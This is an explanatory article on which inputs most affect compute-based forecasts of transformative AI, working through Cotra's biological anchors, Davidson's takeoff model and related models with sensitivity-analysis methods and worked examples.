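# Which inputs matter most in compute-based forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

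## What are these models, and how can one tell which input matters most?

Compute-based forecasts usually estimate when we will have transformative AI (TAI), which is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, projects how fast the computation available to AI developers will grow, and finds the year when there will be enough. As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations per second that the human brain performs to predict human-level AI for 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040, according to the historical sketch in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

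The current generation of these models starts with a draft report that Ajeya Cotra released in 2020. Her median, the year by which a forecast gives a 50% probability, was about 2050. A later model of the same general design gives 2029. Such models can easily have a dozen inputs, and the developers of the AI Futures model admit that only some of theirs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. So it matters which inputs the date depends on most. A guess that moves the date by fifteen years is worth a lot of effort to replace with a measurement, while arguing about one that moves it by two months is mostly a waste of time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, calls for transparent sensitivity analyses of these models, with scrutiny comparable to what climate models get. Language models largely drafted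 the report, with humans directing and fact-checking the work.

In its summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, lists the main reasons to base a forecast on computation. Many successful methods had existed for decades and only became competitive once researchers had enough computation to run them. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between the size of a training run and the performance of the resulting system, suggest that more computation brings predictable gains. Computation also has a unit, which data and algorithms lack. However, something else may be the bottleneck, or a new paradigm may make the extrapolation irrelevant. All the models below assume to some degree that computation is a sound basis for forecasting, and varying the inputs inside a model cannot test that assumption.

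### What the models have in common

Forecasters measure a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The totals are so large that it is easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Google's PaLM language model took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The highest of Cotra's candidate figures for transformative AI is around 10^41 FLOP, about seventeen orders of magnitude more.

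Physical computation is only part of the supply. Researchers keep finding better methods, and each year the same level of performance takes less computation than the year before; the yearly factor is what forecasters mean by algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines the two: it is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the illustration that one FLOP with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. He writes the supply side as a product:

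effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. For example, Cotra assumed that after 2025 algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest run would double every two years. With 2.5 years for algorithms, the product of the three factors doubles 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 times a year, which is 0.39 orders of magnitude, or about 2.5-fold growth.

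The training requirement, on the demand side, is the effective compute that a model's builder thinks the target system needs. This figure depends on which year's algorithms are assumed. At Davidson's illustrative conversion rate, a system that requires 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms requires 10^35 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. Cotra and Davidson use 2020 algorithms as their reference, while Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses 2023 algorithms, so comparing the raw figures directly misstates how much the modelers disagree.

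In the simplest models, transformative AI arrives in the first year that effective compute exceeds the requirement. Even in these models, spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. Cotra caps it at 1% of the largest country's GDP, and Davidson at about 1% of world GDP. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and growth in effective compute slows towards the rate contributed by hardware and algorithms.

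Cotra's model takes the growth rates as given. The forecaster looks at past trends, adjusts them, and types them in. Later modelers make progress depend on research effort, and let AI supply part of that effort. Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, *GATE* (2025), has a typical equation for software:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here S is software efficiency, I is investment in software research, and θ sets the overall scale. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once. A positive φ means that further improvements get harder as the easy ones run out. If investment grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows λ/φ times as fast. That ratio is the software return, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Davidson estimates r at about 1.25 from shaky historical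 data, so if cumulative research spending grows by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by about 31%.

If a model lets AI contribute to research before it can do everything, the modeler also has to specify how much weaker systems can do. Davidson uses the effective FLOP gap, which is the ratio between the compute required to automate all cognitive tasks and the compute required to automate a smaller share, which he sets at 20% by economic value. His best guess is 10^36 FLOP for all tasks and 10^32 for the 20%, a gap of four orders of magnitude. GATE similarly assumes that the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from a starting share to 100%.

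More effective compute automates more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further. The strength of this feedback loop depends on r and on substitutability, which is how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. For example, a laboratory with a million AI programmers may still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the extra programmers add little.

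### Five models and five targets

Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), uses comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model. A single model counts as transformative if running many copies of it would affect the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) keeps Cotra's approach to the requirement and adds research spending and the automation loop. He asks when AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary adjustments profitable and could make them within a year. There must also be enough chips to run all the copies of the AI. He is mainly interested in takeoff speed, the number of years between 20% and 100% automation.

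Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) extrapolates a scaling law instead of using a comparison with the brain. Roughly speaking, it estimates how much training a model would need before a human judge could no longer tell its scientific writing from an expert's over the length of a paper. Epoch AI treats AI that can do this as likely to be transformative.

GATE (2025) places the compute requirement inside a model of the whole economy. A hypothetical planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital, so the model calculates AI spending instead of taking a spending trend as an input. The target is AI that can perform essentially every task in the economy.

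The AI Futures Model (December 2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts when a narrower milestone will arrive: the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company building advanced AI. Its developers infer the requirement for this milestone from time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

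| Model | Target | Does AI speed up research before the target? | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Impact like the industrial revolution's, from one trained model | No | About 2050 |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | All cognitive tasks | Yes | 2043 |
| Direct Approach | Scientific work that passes for an expert's | No | 2029 |
| GATE | Essentially all tasks in the economy | Only through growth and investment | 2034 |
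| AI Futures Model | All coding at an AI company | Yes | Late 2030, with one developer's inputs |

The GATE date is the one the AI Futures developers report for its median inputs. The developer behind the 2030 figure sets his overall estimate later, at mid-2032, mostly to allow for possible mistakes in the model and data shortages.

These dates are forecasts of different events, and the choice of event can affect the date more than anything else. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar milestone, was 69 years later, in 2116. In a compute-based model, changing the definition of the milestone mostly changes how much compute is required. Davidson assumed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs one order of magnitude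 more effective compute than Cotra's transformative AI. In a simple case, it is easy to work out how many years one order of magnitude adds.

### Distance divided by speed

Leave out spending ceilings and research feedback. Let R be the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run today and the requirement, and let g be the number of orders gained each year. Then the time to arrival is

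T = R / g

Davidson uses the same relation for a first estimate of takeoff speed. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude at an average of half an order of magnitude a year takes eight years.

Suppose R is 12 and the growth rate is either 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year, two rates that come up again later in the history of revised forecasts. The base-10 logarithm of a yearly growth factor gives the growth in orders of magnitude per year.

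| | Growth of 3.6x a year | Growth of 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude gained per year (g) | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Years to cover 12 orders | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| Extra years if the distance is 13 orders | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Years saved if g rises by 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds 1/g years to the forecast, which is 1.8 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and 1.0 year if it grows 10.7-fold. If two people disagree about the requirement by a factor of a thousand, their forecasts are 5.4 years apart at the slower rate and 2.9 years apart at the faster one, so the requirement matters less when growth is faster. Further increases in g also matter less when growth is faster, and this effect is stronger, because the time saved by a small increase in g is proportional to R/g².

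The lower rows of the table show steepness, the number of years the date moves per unit of change in an input. Steepness alone does not settle which input matters most, partly because it depends on the units, and there is no natural way to compare an order of magnitude of requirement with a tenth of an order of magnitude of yearly growth. If one compares percentage changes instead, the inputs matter about equally. Raising R by 10% lengthens T by 10%, and raising g by 10% shortens it by about 9%, whatever the starting values.

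Uncertainty breaks the tie, because an input's contribution is its steepness multiplied by its uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster thinks R could lie anywhere from 8 to 16. At the slower growth rate, the arrival time then ranges from 14.4 to 28.8 years, a swing of over 14 years. Moving growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold, with R at 12, gives a swing of about 10 years, so the requirement matters more. Now suppose that better evidence narrows R to between 11 and 13. Its swing shrinks to 3.6 years, and growth now matters much more, even though the equation and every steepness in it are unchanged.

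A published ranking of inputs depends as much on the ranges the model's builder chose as on the model itself, and for many inputs those ranges are based on judgement. This is probably the most important thing to keep in mind when reading such a ranking.

### How modelers measure influence

The most common procedure is the one-at-a-time test. The modeler changes a single input, usually from a low to a high value, keeps all others at their defaults, and records how much the output changes. A tornado chart shows the results as horizontal bars, one for each input, sorted from longest to shortest. Davidson tested his model this way, moving each input from a "conservative" to an "aggressive" value. Epoch AI wrote the code, and its announcement of the website that accompanies his report, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes the test as a "superficial" sensitivity analysis, which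 seems fair.

A ranking from such a test applies only to the output tested. Davidson's ranking is for takeoff speed, not the date of arrival, and changing an input can affect the two in opposite ways. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a narrower effective FLOP gap makes takeoff faster but delays arrival, because AI starts helping with research later.

The deeper weakness of one-at-a-time tests is that they can miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for six years, until spending hits its ceiling, and by half an order a year after that. A requirement five orders away takes five years to reach. Raising the ceiling so that fast growth lasts eight years does not change that date, so the ceiling's bar on a tornado chart would have zero length. For a requirement twelve orders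 away, the wait is 18 years under the lower ceiling and 16 under the higher one. The ceiling matters only when the requirement is high, so a test that holds the requirement at a low default will miss its effect.

A Monte Carlo simulation deals with part of this problem. The modeler gives every input a probability distribution, draws a value for each at random, computes the date, and repeats the process thousands of times (Davidson used 10,000 draws). The resulting distribution of dates shows the median and the early tail, meaning the dates by which the forecast gives arrival only a low probability, such as 10%. To find out which inputs matter, an analyst can then rank the draws by an input, rank them again by date, and measure how well the two rankings agree. This rank correlation is less distorted than a correlation of raw values when the dates spread over a century. But it is a reliable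 measure only if the date moves in one direction as the input rises. An input that brings arrival forward over half its range and delays it over the other half could have a rank correlation near zero.

Correlated inputs cause more trouble. In Davidson's runs, a high requirement tends to come with slower growth of investment, because he reasoned that investment can grow faster from a lower base. A rank correlation between the requirement and the date would therefore partly reflect the effect of slow investment growth. He also discarded and redrew combinations which implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, and this lowered the median effective FLOP gap in the sample from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. Redrawing was reasonable, but it meant that the inputs analysed were not quite the ones he had specified, which makes the influence of any single input harder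 to isolate.

Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, go further by dividing up the output's variance, which is its average squared distance from the mean. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the input's true value. Its total index also includes the variance from its interactions with other inputs. For example, suppose the requirement R is either 8 or 16 and yearly growth is either 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold, with all four combinations equally likely. Arrival takes 14.4 or 28.8 years with slower growth and 7.8 or 15.5 years with faster growth. The requirement alone accounts for 53% of the variance, growth alone for 42%, and their interaction for the other 5%. If R is instead either 11 or 13, the requirement's share drops to 7% and growth's rises to 92%. Sobol indices handle interactions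 properly, but they depend on the width of the input ranges just as much as a tornado chart does.

Variance-based measures are hard to apply to timeline models. The standard version requires independent inputs, and the inputs to Davidson's model are not independent. It also requires a date from every draw, and many draws in these models have none. Cotra's distribution gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and the Direct Approach gives 91%. An analyst who enters 2100 for the remaining draws will get a different variance, and possibly a different ranking of inputs, from one who enters 2200. It may be more sensible to analyse another output, such as the probability of arrival by 2040, but the resulting ranking would apply only to that year.

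Ablation means removing or neutralising one part of a model to see how the output changes. It suits mechanisms better than numerical inputs, because a mechanism such as "AI helps with research" has no obvious low and high values to test. In Davidson's report, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 12 years with his best-guess inputs and no AI automation, and about 5 years with automation included, so automation shortens takeoff by about 7 years in that scenario. But the number of years saved depends on the rest of the model. The same proportional speed-up would save only about 3 years on a path that would otherwise take 5. When several parts change together, the effect attributed to each depends on the order in which the analyst changes them, unless the analyst averages over the possible orders.

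Ablation can also fail to remove all of a component. Many AI researchers say AI tools already speed up their work, although the size of the effect is unclear. If they are right, recently measured rates of algorithmic progress already include some of the feedback. A modeler who switches the feedback off but keeps the measured rate removes only some of it and will underestimate its effect.

None of these methods can measure the importance of an input that a model leaves out. Davidson does not model data or training environments, GATE leaves out the availability and quality of data, and the AI Futures developers implicitly assume that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Sensitivity tests of these models therefore can't show how a shortage of data would affect the date. Davidson thinks this omission could bias takeoff estimates in either direction, depending on how quickly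 developers can produce more data. The AI Futures developer who moved his own estimate to mid-2032 gave data as one of his reasons.

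## Which inputs move the biological anchors forecast?

Cotra's 2020 model is the easiest of the five to analyze one component at a time, because its four components do not affect one another. They are the training requirement with 2020 algorithms, algorithmic progress, the price of computation, and spending on the largest training run. The numbers are less settled than the structure. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, her note announcing the work, Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux" and said that she had not yet pinned down many of the inputs.

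### How Cotra built the forecast

To estimate the training requirement, Cotra treats the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. It is hard to say how much computation went into "training" a brain, so she uses six estimates, which she calls anchors, and gives each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis for the training requirement | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Algorithms halve it every | Limit on algorithmic gains |
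|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 15% | 10^32 | 3 years | 2 orders |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 | 3 years | 3 orders |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, 1,000 to a million seconds | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 orders |
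| Long horizon | Brain-like network, a million to a billion seconds | 20% | 10^37 | 2 years | 4 orders |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 orders |

The weights and medians come from Epoch AI's summary. Another listing of Cotra's settings swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and in her own text she puts the short-horizon median nearer 10^31 and the long-horizon median nearer 10^38. These discrepancies matter very little. The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

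The lifetime and evolution anchors count computation directly. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a low weight partly because it implies a good chance that a training run the size of the one for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, AlphaStar, would already have been transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as fast as a nematode worm.

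The other four anchors start from the speed of the brain, about 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at ten times that speed, to allow for artificial networks being less efficient than brains. The training requirement is then the computation per "subjective second" (the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second) multiplied by the number of subjective seconds of training. More parameters require more data points, which can vary in length. Cotra calls this length the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. Predicting the next sentence of an essay gives feedback almost at once, while a research project may give none for months.

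According to Epoch AI, Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, and it spans nine orders of magnitude. Karnofsky reports in his lay summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Some thought Cotra's horizons were too long, because a system that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce a whole essay by repeating that short task.

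Cotra says she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. A survey of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra used longer halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has trained. She also capped how far algorithms could ever improve on their 2020 level, as the table shows.

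The price of computation falls by six orders of magnitude, which takes about 50 years at Cotra's halving time, and then levels off. Spending rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches the 1% ceiling.

Together these inputs give an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She ran more aggressive and more conservative versions, and Karnofsky notes that nearly all of them make transformative AI likely this century.

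A rough calculation comes close to the forecast's central date. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, 11.5 orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon requirement. At Cotra's growth rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, closing that gap would take 29 years, until 2049. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out both the rapid growth she expected before 2025 and the limits that slow growth later.

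### Does it matter which anchor is right?

Sarma and colleagues write that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can shift the forecast by decades, though they give no calculation. The blogger Scott Alexander seems to claim the opposite in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

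Alexander's claim can be checked against the table. The weighted average of the exponents is 34.8, and the exponent for the medium-horizon anchor alone is 34.5. Swapping the two disputed weights, or using the medians from Cotra's text, gives averages between 34.6 and 34.9. Dropping the other five anchors therefore lowers the typical requirement by less than half an order of magnitude, which moves the forecast about a year earlier at 0.39 orders of magnitude a year.

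The 10% probability that Cotra did not assign to any anchor has a larger effect than the choice of anchors. Dropping it and scaling the rest up to 100% moves the median from 2052 to around 2049, when the original curve reaches 45%.

However, the effects of removing anchors cancel only if the forecaster removes them from both the high and low ends. Removing the long-horizon and evolution anchors lowers the average exponent from 34.8 to 33.1, while removing the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors raises it to 36.4. Someone who is sure that evolution is irrelevant but keeps the lifetime anchor should therefore expect an earlier date.

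Alexander's second argument, that the differences between horizon lengths are small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude to be covered, is weaker. The short and long horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, which is 13 years of growth at Cotra's rate and about five years at the 10.7-fold yearly rate that Alexander takes from later data. Horizon length looks minor to him in 2026 because growth was much faster than Cotra assumed, but it made a large difference in her own model.

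*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to the cancellation argument on other grounds. Suppose an economist's growth forecast included a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens sharing their technology. The two might cancel out, but nobody would trust the middle of the forecast. This seems right as a point about credibility, because cancellation makes the date insensitive to the weights without providing evidence that the medium-horizon anchor is in the right place.

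### What happens when every requirement moves

Every anchor except evolution uses the estimate of the brain's speed. Unlike a change in the weights, a change in that estimate therefore moves anchors with 80% of the total weight in the same direction, with no offsetting effects.

The published curve gives a rough idea of how far the date would move. Cotra's distribution covers about twenty orders of magnitude, at around 5 percentage points per order. Making every requirement ten times smaller therefore adds about 5 points to the probability of arrival in any given year, and the new median falls where the old curve stood at 45%. Interpolating between the dates for 8%, 47%, 50% and 75% (the last is about 2085) gives these medians:

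| Change in all requirements | Point on the original curve | New median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times smaller | 35% | 2044 |
| 10 times smaller | 45% | 2049 |
| None | 50% | 2052 |
| 10 times larger | 55% | 2059 |
| 1,000 times larger | 65% | 2072 |

Raising the compute requirement a thousandfold delays the median forecast by twenty years, while lowering it a thousandfold brings the forecast forward by only eight. In the early decades, algorithms improve, computing gets cheaper and spending rises, so meeting a requirement ten times larger takes an extra 2.6 years. Leaving aside economic growth, it takes about 4.2 years once spending reaches its ceiling, and about 8.3 once algorithms have also stopped improving.

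Sarma and colleagues are right about upward revisions if "modest" can include a thousandfold increase in the training requirement. An increase that large is more plausible than it sounds, because a larger network needs both more computation per subjective second and more data. If data has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, a network 30 times larger needs about 1,000 times the training, and published estimates of the brain's speed differ by more than a factor of 30. But changing the estimate of the brain's speed by a factor of two or three moves the median forecast by only a few years, and no plausible downward revision moves it by decades.

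### Hobbhahn's reruns

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, put his own values into Cotra's model about two years after the report came out. He ran three versions: a best guess, an aggressive version, and an "independent impression" that also allows for wars, pandemics and other disruptions outside the model.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Independent impression | Best guess | Aggressive |
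|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 3 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's speed relative to the brain | 10 times | 0.6 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times |
| Weight on lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 40% | 34% | 56% |
| Weight on evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
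| Median | 2052 | 2041 | 2036 | 2032 |

Each median reflects all the changes together, so the table does not show how much each one contributed. Expressing every change in orders of magnitude gives a rough estimate of each contribution for the best guess.

The new anchor weights lower the average requirement by about 0.8 orders of magnitude. Shrinking the model from ten times the brain's speed to a third of it cuts the neural network requirements by at least 1.5 orders, and by as much as 3 if data grows in proportion to parameters. For the medium-horizon anchor, faster algorithms gain 0.9 orders by 2036, or 0.6 if Cotra's limit on algorithmic gains still applies, and slower hardware offsets 0.2 of that gain. The smaller model was therefore probably the most important change. As Alexander notes, Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, but that guess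 seems to have affected his rerun less than the smaller model did.

The reweighting also affected the forecast here, unlike in Alexander's ablation. Hobbhahn took weight from the evolution and genome anchors and added most of it near the bottom of the range, so his changes did not cancel out.

Hobbhahn says he collected his disagreements with the report before he saw where they led, and would still have published them if they had pointed to later dates. By December 2023 he thought that even his aggressive version was too slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model, recalls adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet in the same way and getting a median of about 2030. Cotra herself had moved her forecast to 2040 by 2022. Since careful people can get either 2030 or 2052 from the model, a sceptic can fairly ask what it contributes. Kokotajlo answers that working through the inputs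 changed his intuitions, although he accepts that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

### Does the forecast rest on cheaper hardware?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model depends mostly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even a method as expensive as re-running evolution becomes affordable, and the details of the anchors hardly matter.

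His evidence was a sensitivity test on the price of computation. With Cotra's full price forecast, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is 78%. It drops to 52% if prices fall by only about three orders of magnitude, and to 34% if they never fall below their 2020 level. In that last case, the whole chance comes from better algorithms and higher spending.

Hardware matters so much because the forecast relies on it for much of the fall in training costs. Karnofsky's ballpark figure for training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks, at the prices of the time, is a million trillion dollars. One per cent of American GDP was then about $200 billion, so the cost has to fall by 6.7 orders of magnitude before anyone can pay it. Cotra's limits allow algorithms to contribute three or four of those orders on the medium and long horizons. Cheaper hardware has to supply the rest. If hardware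 prices halve every 2.5 years, that takes 22 to 31 years, which puts the end date close to her median.

Defenders of the model replied that nostalgebraist had varied the input over six or seven orders of magnitude, a huge range given that physics sets an upper limit and ordinary extrapolation a lower one. They added that he had tested the chance of transformative AI by 2100, and that the chance over the next ten or twenty years would change much less. Both points are fair. From 2020 to 2030, the price trend contributes only four halvings, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.9 by 2052.

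The trend may still not last as long as Cotra assumed. The discussion of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. One factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1% of world output in the late 2040s and all of it by about 2080. Costs this high would come too late to affect a forecast of 2030, but they could push back one of 2052.

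In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies to nostalgebraist that he regards the continuation of Moore's law as a background assumption, like no meteor hitting the Earth, and that he thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before the trend breaks. This answers the charge that the assumption was unreasonable, but it does not show that the forecast was insensitive to it. Even if the trend holds, the forecast depends on it heavily, because reaching the median date requires assuming that hardware becomes 3.9 orders of magnitude cheaper.

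Alexander concedes nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model's output can depend mostly on one or two guesses. He thinks the guess that mattered here was algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist had mentioned almost as an aside, and that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Following Hobbhahn, he also suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much this input mattered if Cotra had used distributions for the halving times instead of fixed values.

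The importance of algorithmic progress depends on whether the analyst varies its speed or its limit, both of which Cotra specified. If the compute required halves every two years, algorithmic progress reaches its medium-horizon limit of three orders of magnitude by 2040. Halving every 16 months reaches that limit by 2033, so the faster rate makes no difference after 2040. Even if all three orders had arrived in 2020, physical computation would still have had to grow by 8.5 orders from GPT-3's level, which would take 31 years at Cotra's rates for prices and spending and put the date at 2051. A test that varied only the speed would therefore have ranked algorithmic progress near the bottom of the inputs, and Alexander's correction works only if the limit is removed too.

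## Which inputs move Davidson's takeoff model?

Unlike Cotra's model, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has partly capable AI do some research and some ordinary work in the economy. Although he starts from her estimates of the training requirement, his median date is about ten years earlier than hers.

### One step of the simulation

The model runs forward in time and repeats the same calculation at each step:

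1. Multiply software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Look up the share of cognitive tasks that a run of that size can automate.
3. Work out how much the automated tasks add to software research, to hardware research and to the production of goods and services.
4. Use the results to update software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and the money available for training, and go back to the start.

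The second step needs a FLOP threshold for automating each share of tasks. The model's code derives these thresholds from Davidson's defaults of 10^36 FLOP for all tasks and 10^32 for 20% of them. The difference between the two, four orders of magnitude, is the effective FLOP gap. Automating 50% of tasks takes 10^33.7 FLOP, automating 5% takes 10^30.6, and below 10^30 AI automates nothing.

For the third step, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical summary on the model's website, gives one production function for each of the three activities. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in an activity. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many of them, and output doubles as long as AI keeps up with what people used to produce. It can rise further if there are many more AI workers than there were people, but the tasks that still need people hold it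 back. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, output grows by a factor between

1 / (1 − x) and [1 / (1 − x)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that describes substitutability. At Davidson's default of −0.5 the exponent is 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by somewhere between 1.25 and 2, automating 50% multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late.

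The full model also includes tasks that only machinery can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no extra machinery would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research a hundredfold. In software research, computation for experiments takes the place of machinery.

The fourth step depends on research returns, which are much higher for hardware than for software. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, while each doubling for software research doubles software efficiency 1.25 times. Forethought's later study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives a similar median estimate for software, 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

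Investment also speeds up once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, when investors "wake up" to its potential. The share of the world's AI chips used by the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap, total spending on chips doubles every three years, and growth in hardware research spending jumps from about 4% to 17% a year. Chips improve faster only after a delay, because progress depends on cumulative research, which grows slowly even when annual spending jumps. In one of Davidson's examples, growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to rise from 5% to 10%.

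Epoch AI's website differs slightly from Davidson's report. The website states the requirement in terms of 2022 algorithms, while the report uses 2020 algorithms, and the site's description gives a median date of 2045. At the software growth rate Davidson assumes, two years of progress changes the requirement by less than a factor of two, so the difference in algorithm year should hardly affect which inputs matter.

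### What moves the length of takeoff

From his one-at-a-time test, which Epoch AI calls superficial, Davidson ranks the most important inputs for the length of takeoff as follows:

1. The training requirement for full automation.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The parallelisation penalty, which is how much progress falls short of doubling when research effort doubles.
4. Software returns.
5. How much easier it is to automate research than the rest of the economy.
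6. How strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research.
7. How far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

Davidson gives two reasons why the requirement ranks first, even though takeoff starts only when AI reaches the 20% threshold. A low requirement limits the size of the gap, because the gap cannot be six orders of magnitude if full automation is only five away. It also means that takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap just by tripling that share every year. The test holds the gap fixed, so the second reason probably explains more of the ranking than the first.

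The parallelisation penalty is more surprising in third place. If research input rises n-fold in a year, useful input rises only by a factor of n^λ, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Davidson's best guess for λ is about two thirds, so ten times the researchers do 4.6 times the useful work. But as he shows in an appendix to the full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), this has no effect on the forecast while research grows steadily. In that case

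growth of software efficiency = λ × r × growth of research input

and historical data determine only the product of λ and r. A forecaster who assumes a harsher penalty has to infer higher returns from the same history, and the two cancel. They stop cancelling when research input suddenly grows faster than before, because a harsher penalty lengthens the delay before progress catches up. Takeoff is exactly when this happens, as large numbers of AI researchers join the effort.

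Software returns, the ease of automating research and how much the tasks left to humans slow progress all affect how strongly AI speeds up its own development. For example, by the time AI can do 20% of the work in the economy, it may already do 40% of the work in AI research.

The last input on the list accounts for the fact that a model can often do better if it has longer to think. Davidson suggests that a training run ten times too small might still be enough if the resulting model gets a hundred times the thinking time. By his default figures, there would be plenty of computation for this, enough to run about 10 trillion copies of the first AI that can do everything.

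The order would probably change with different defaults. David Schneider-Joseph, who reviewed the work before publication, argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that varying one input while holding the others at their defaults can mislead if the model is more sensitive around those defaults than elsewhere. He asked for the average effect of each input over the plausible values of all the others, the same calculation for each pair of inputs, and correlations across the Monte Carlo runs.

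### What moves the date of arrival

Davidson's list ranks inputs by how much they affect takeoff length. Comparisons elsewhere in his summary show roughly which inputs matter for the date of full automation.

| Change | Effect on the date | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Median requirement of about 10^31 instead of 10^36 | About 10 years earlier | Median falls from 2.9 to 1.7 years |
| AI helps before it can do everything | About 6 years earlier | Falls from about 12 to 5 years |
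| Extra thinking time can replace training | About 5 years earlier | Seventh in the ranking |
| Software improves faster than the default | 2 to 5 years earlier | Shorter |

These effects come from different starting scenarios, so their exact order is uncertain. The requirement leads both rankings only because it is so uncertain. Changing it by one order of magnitude moves the date by about two years, less than most of the other changes in the table.

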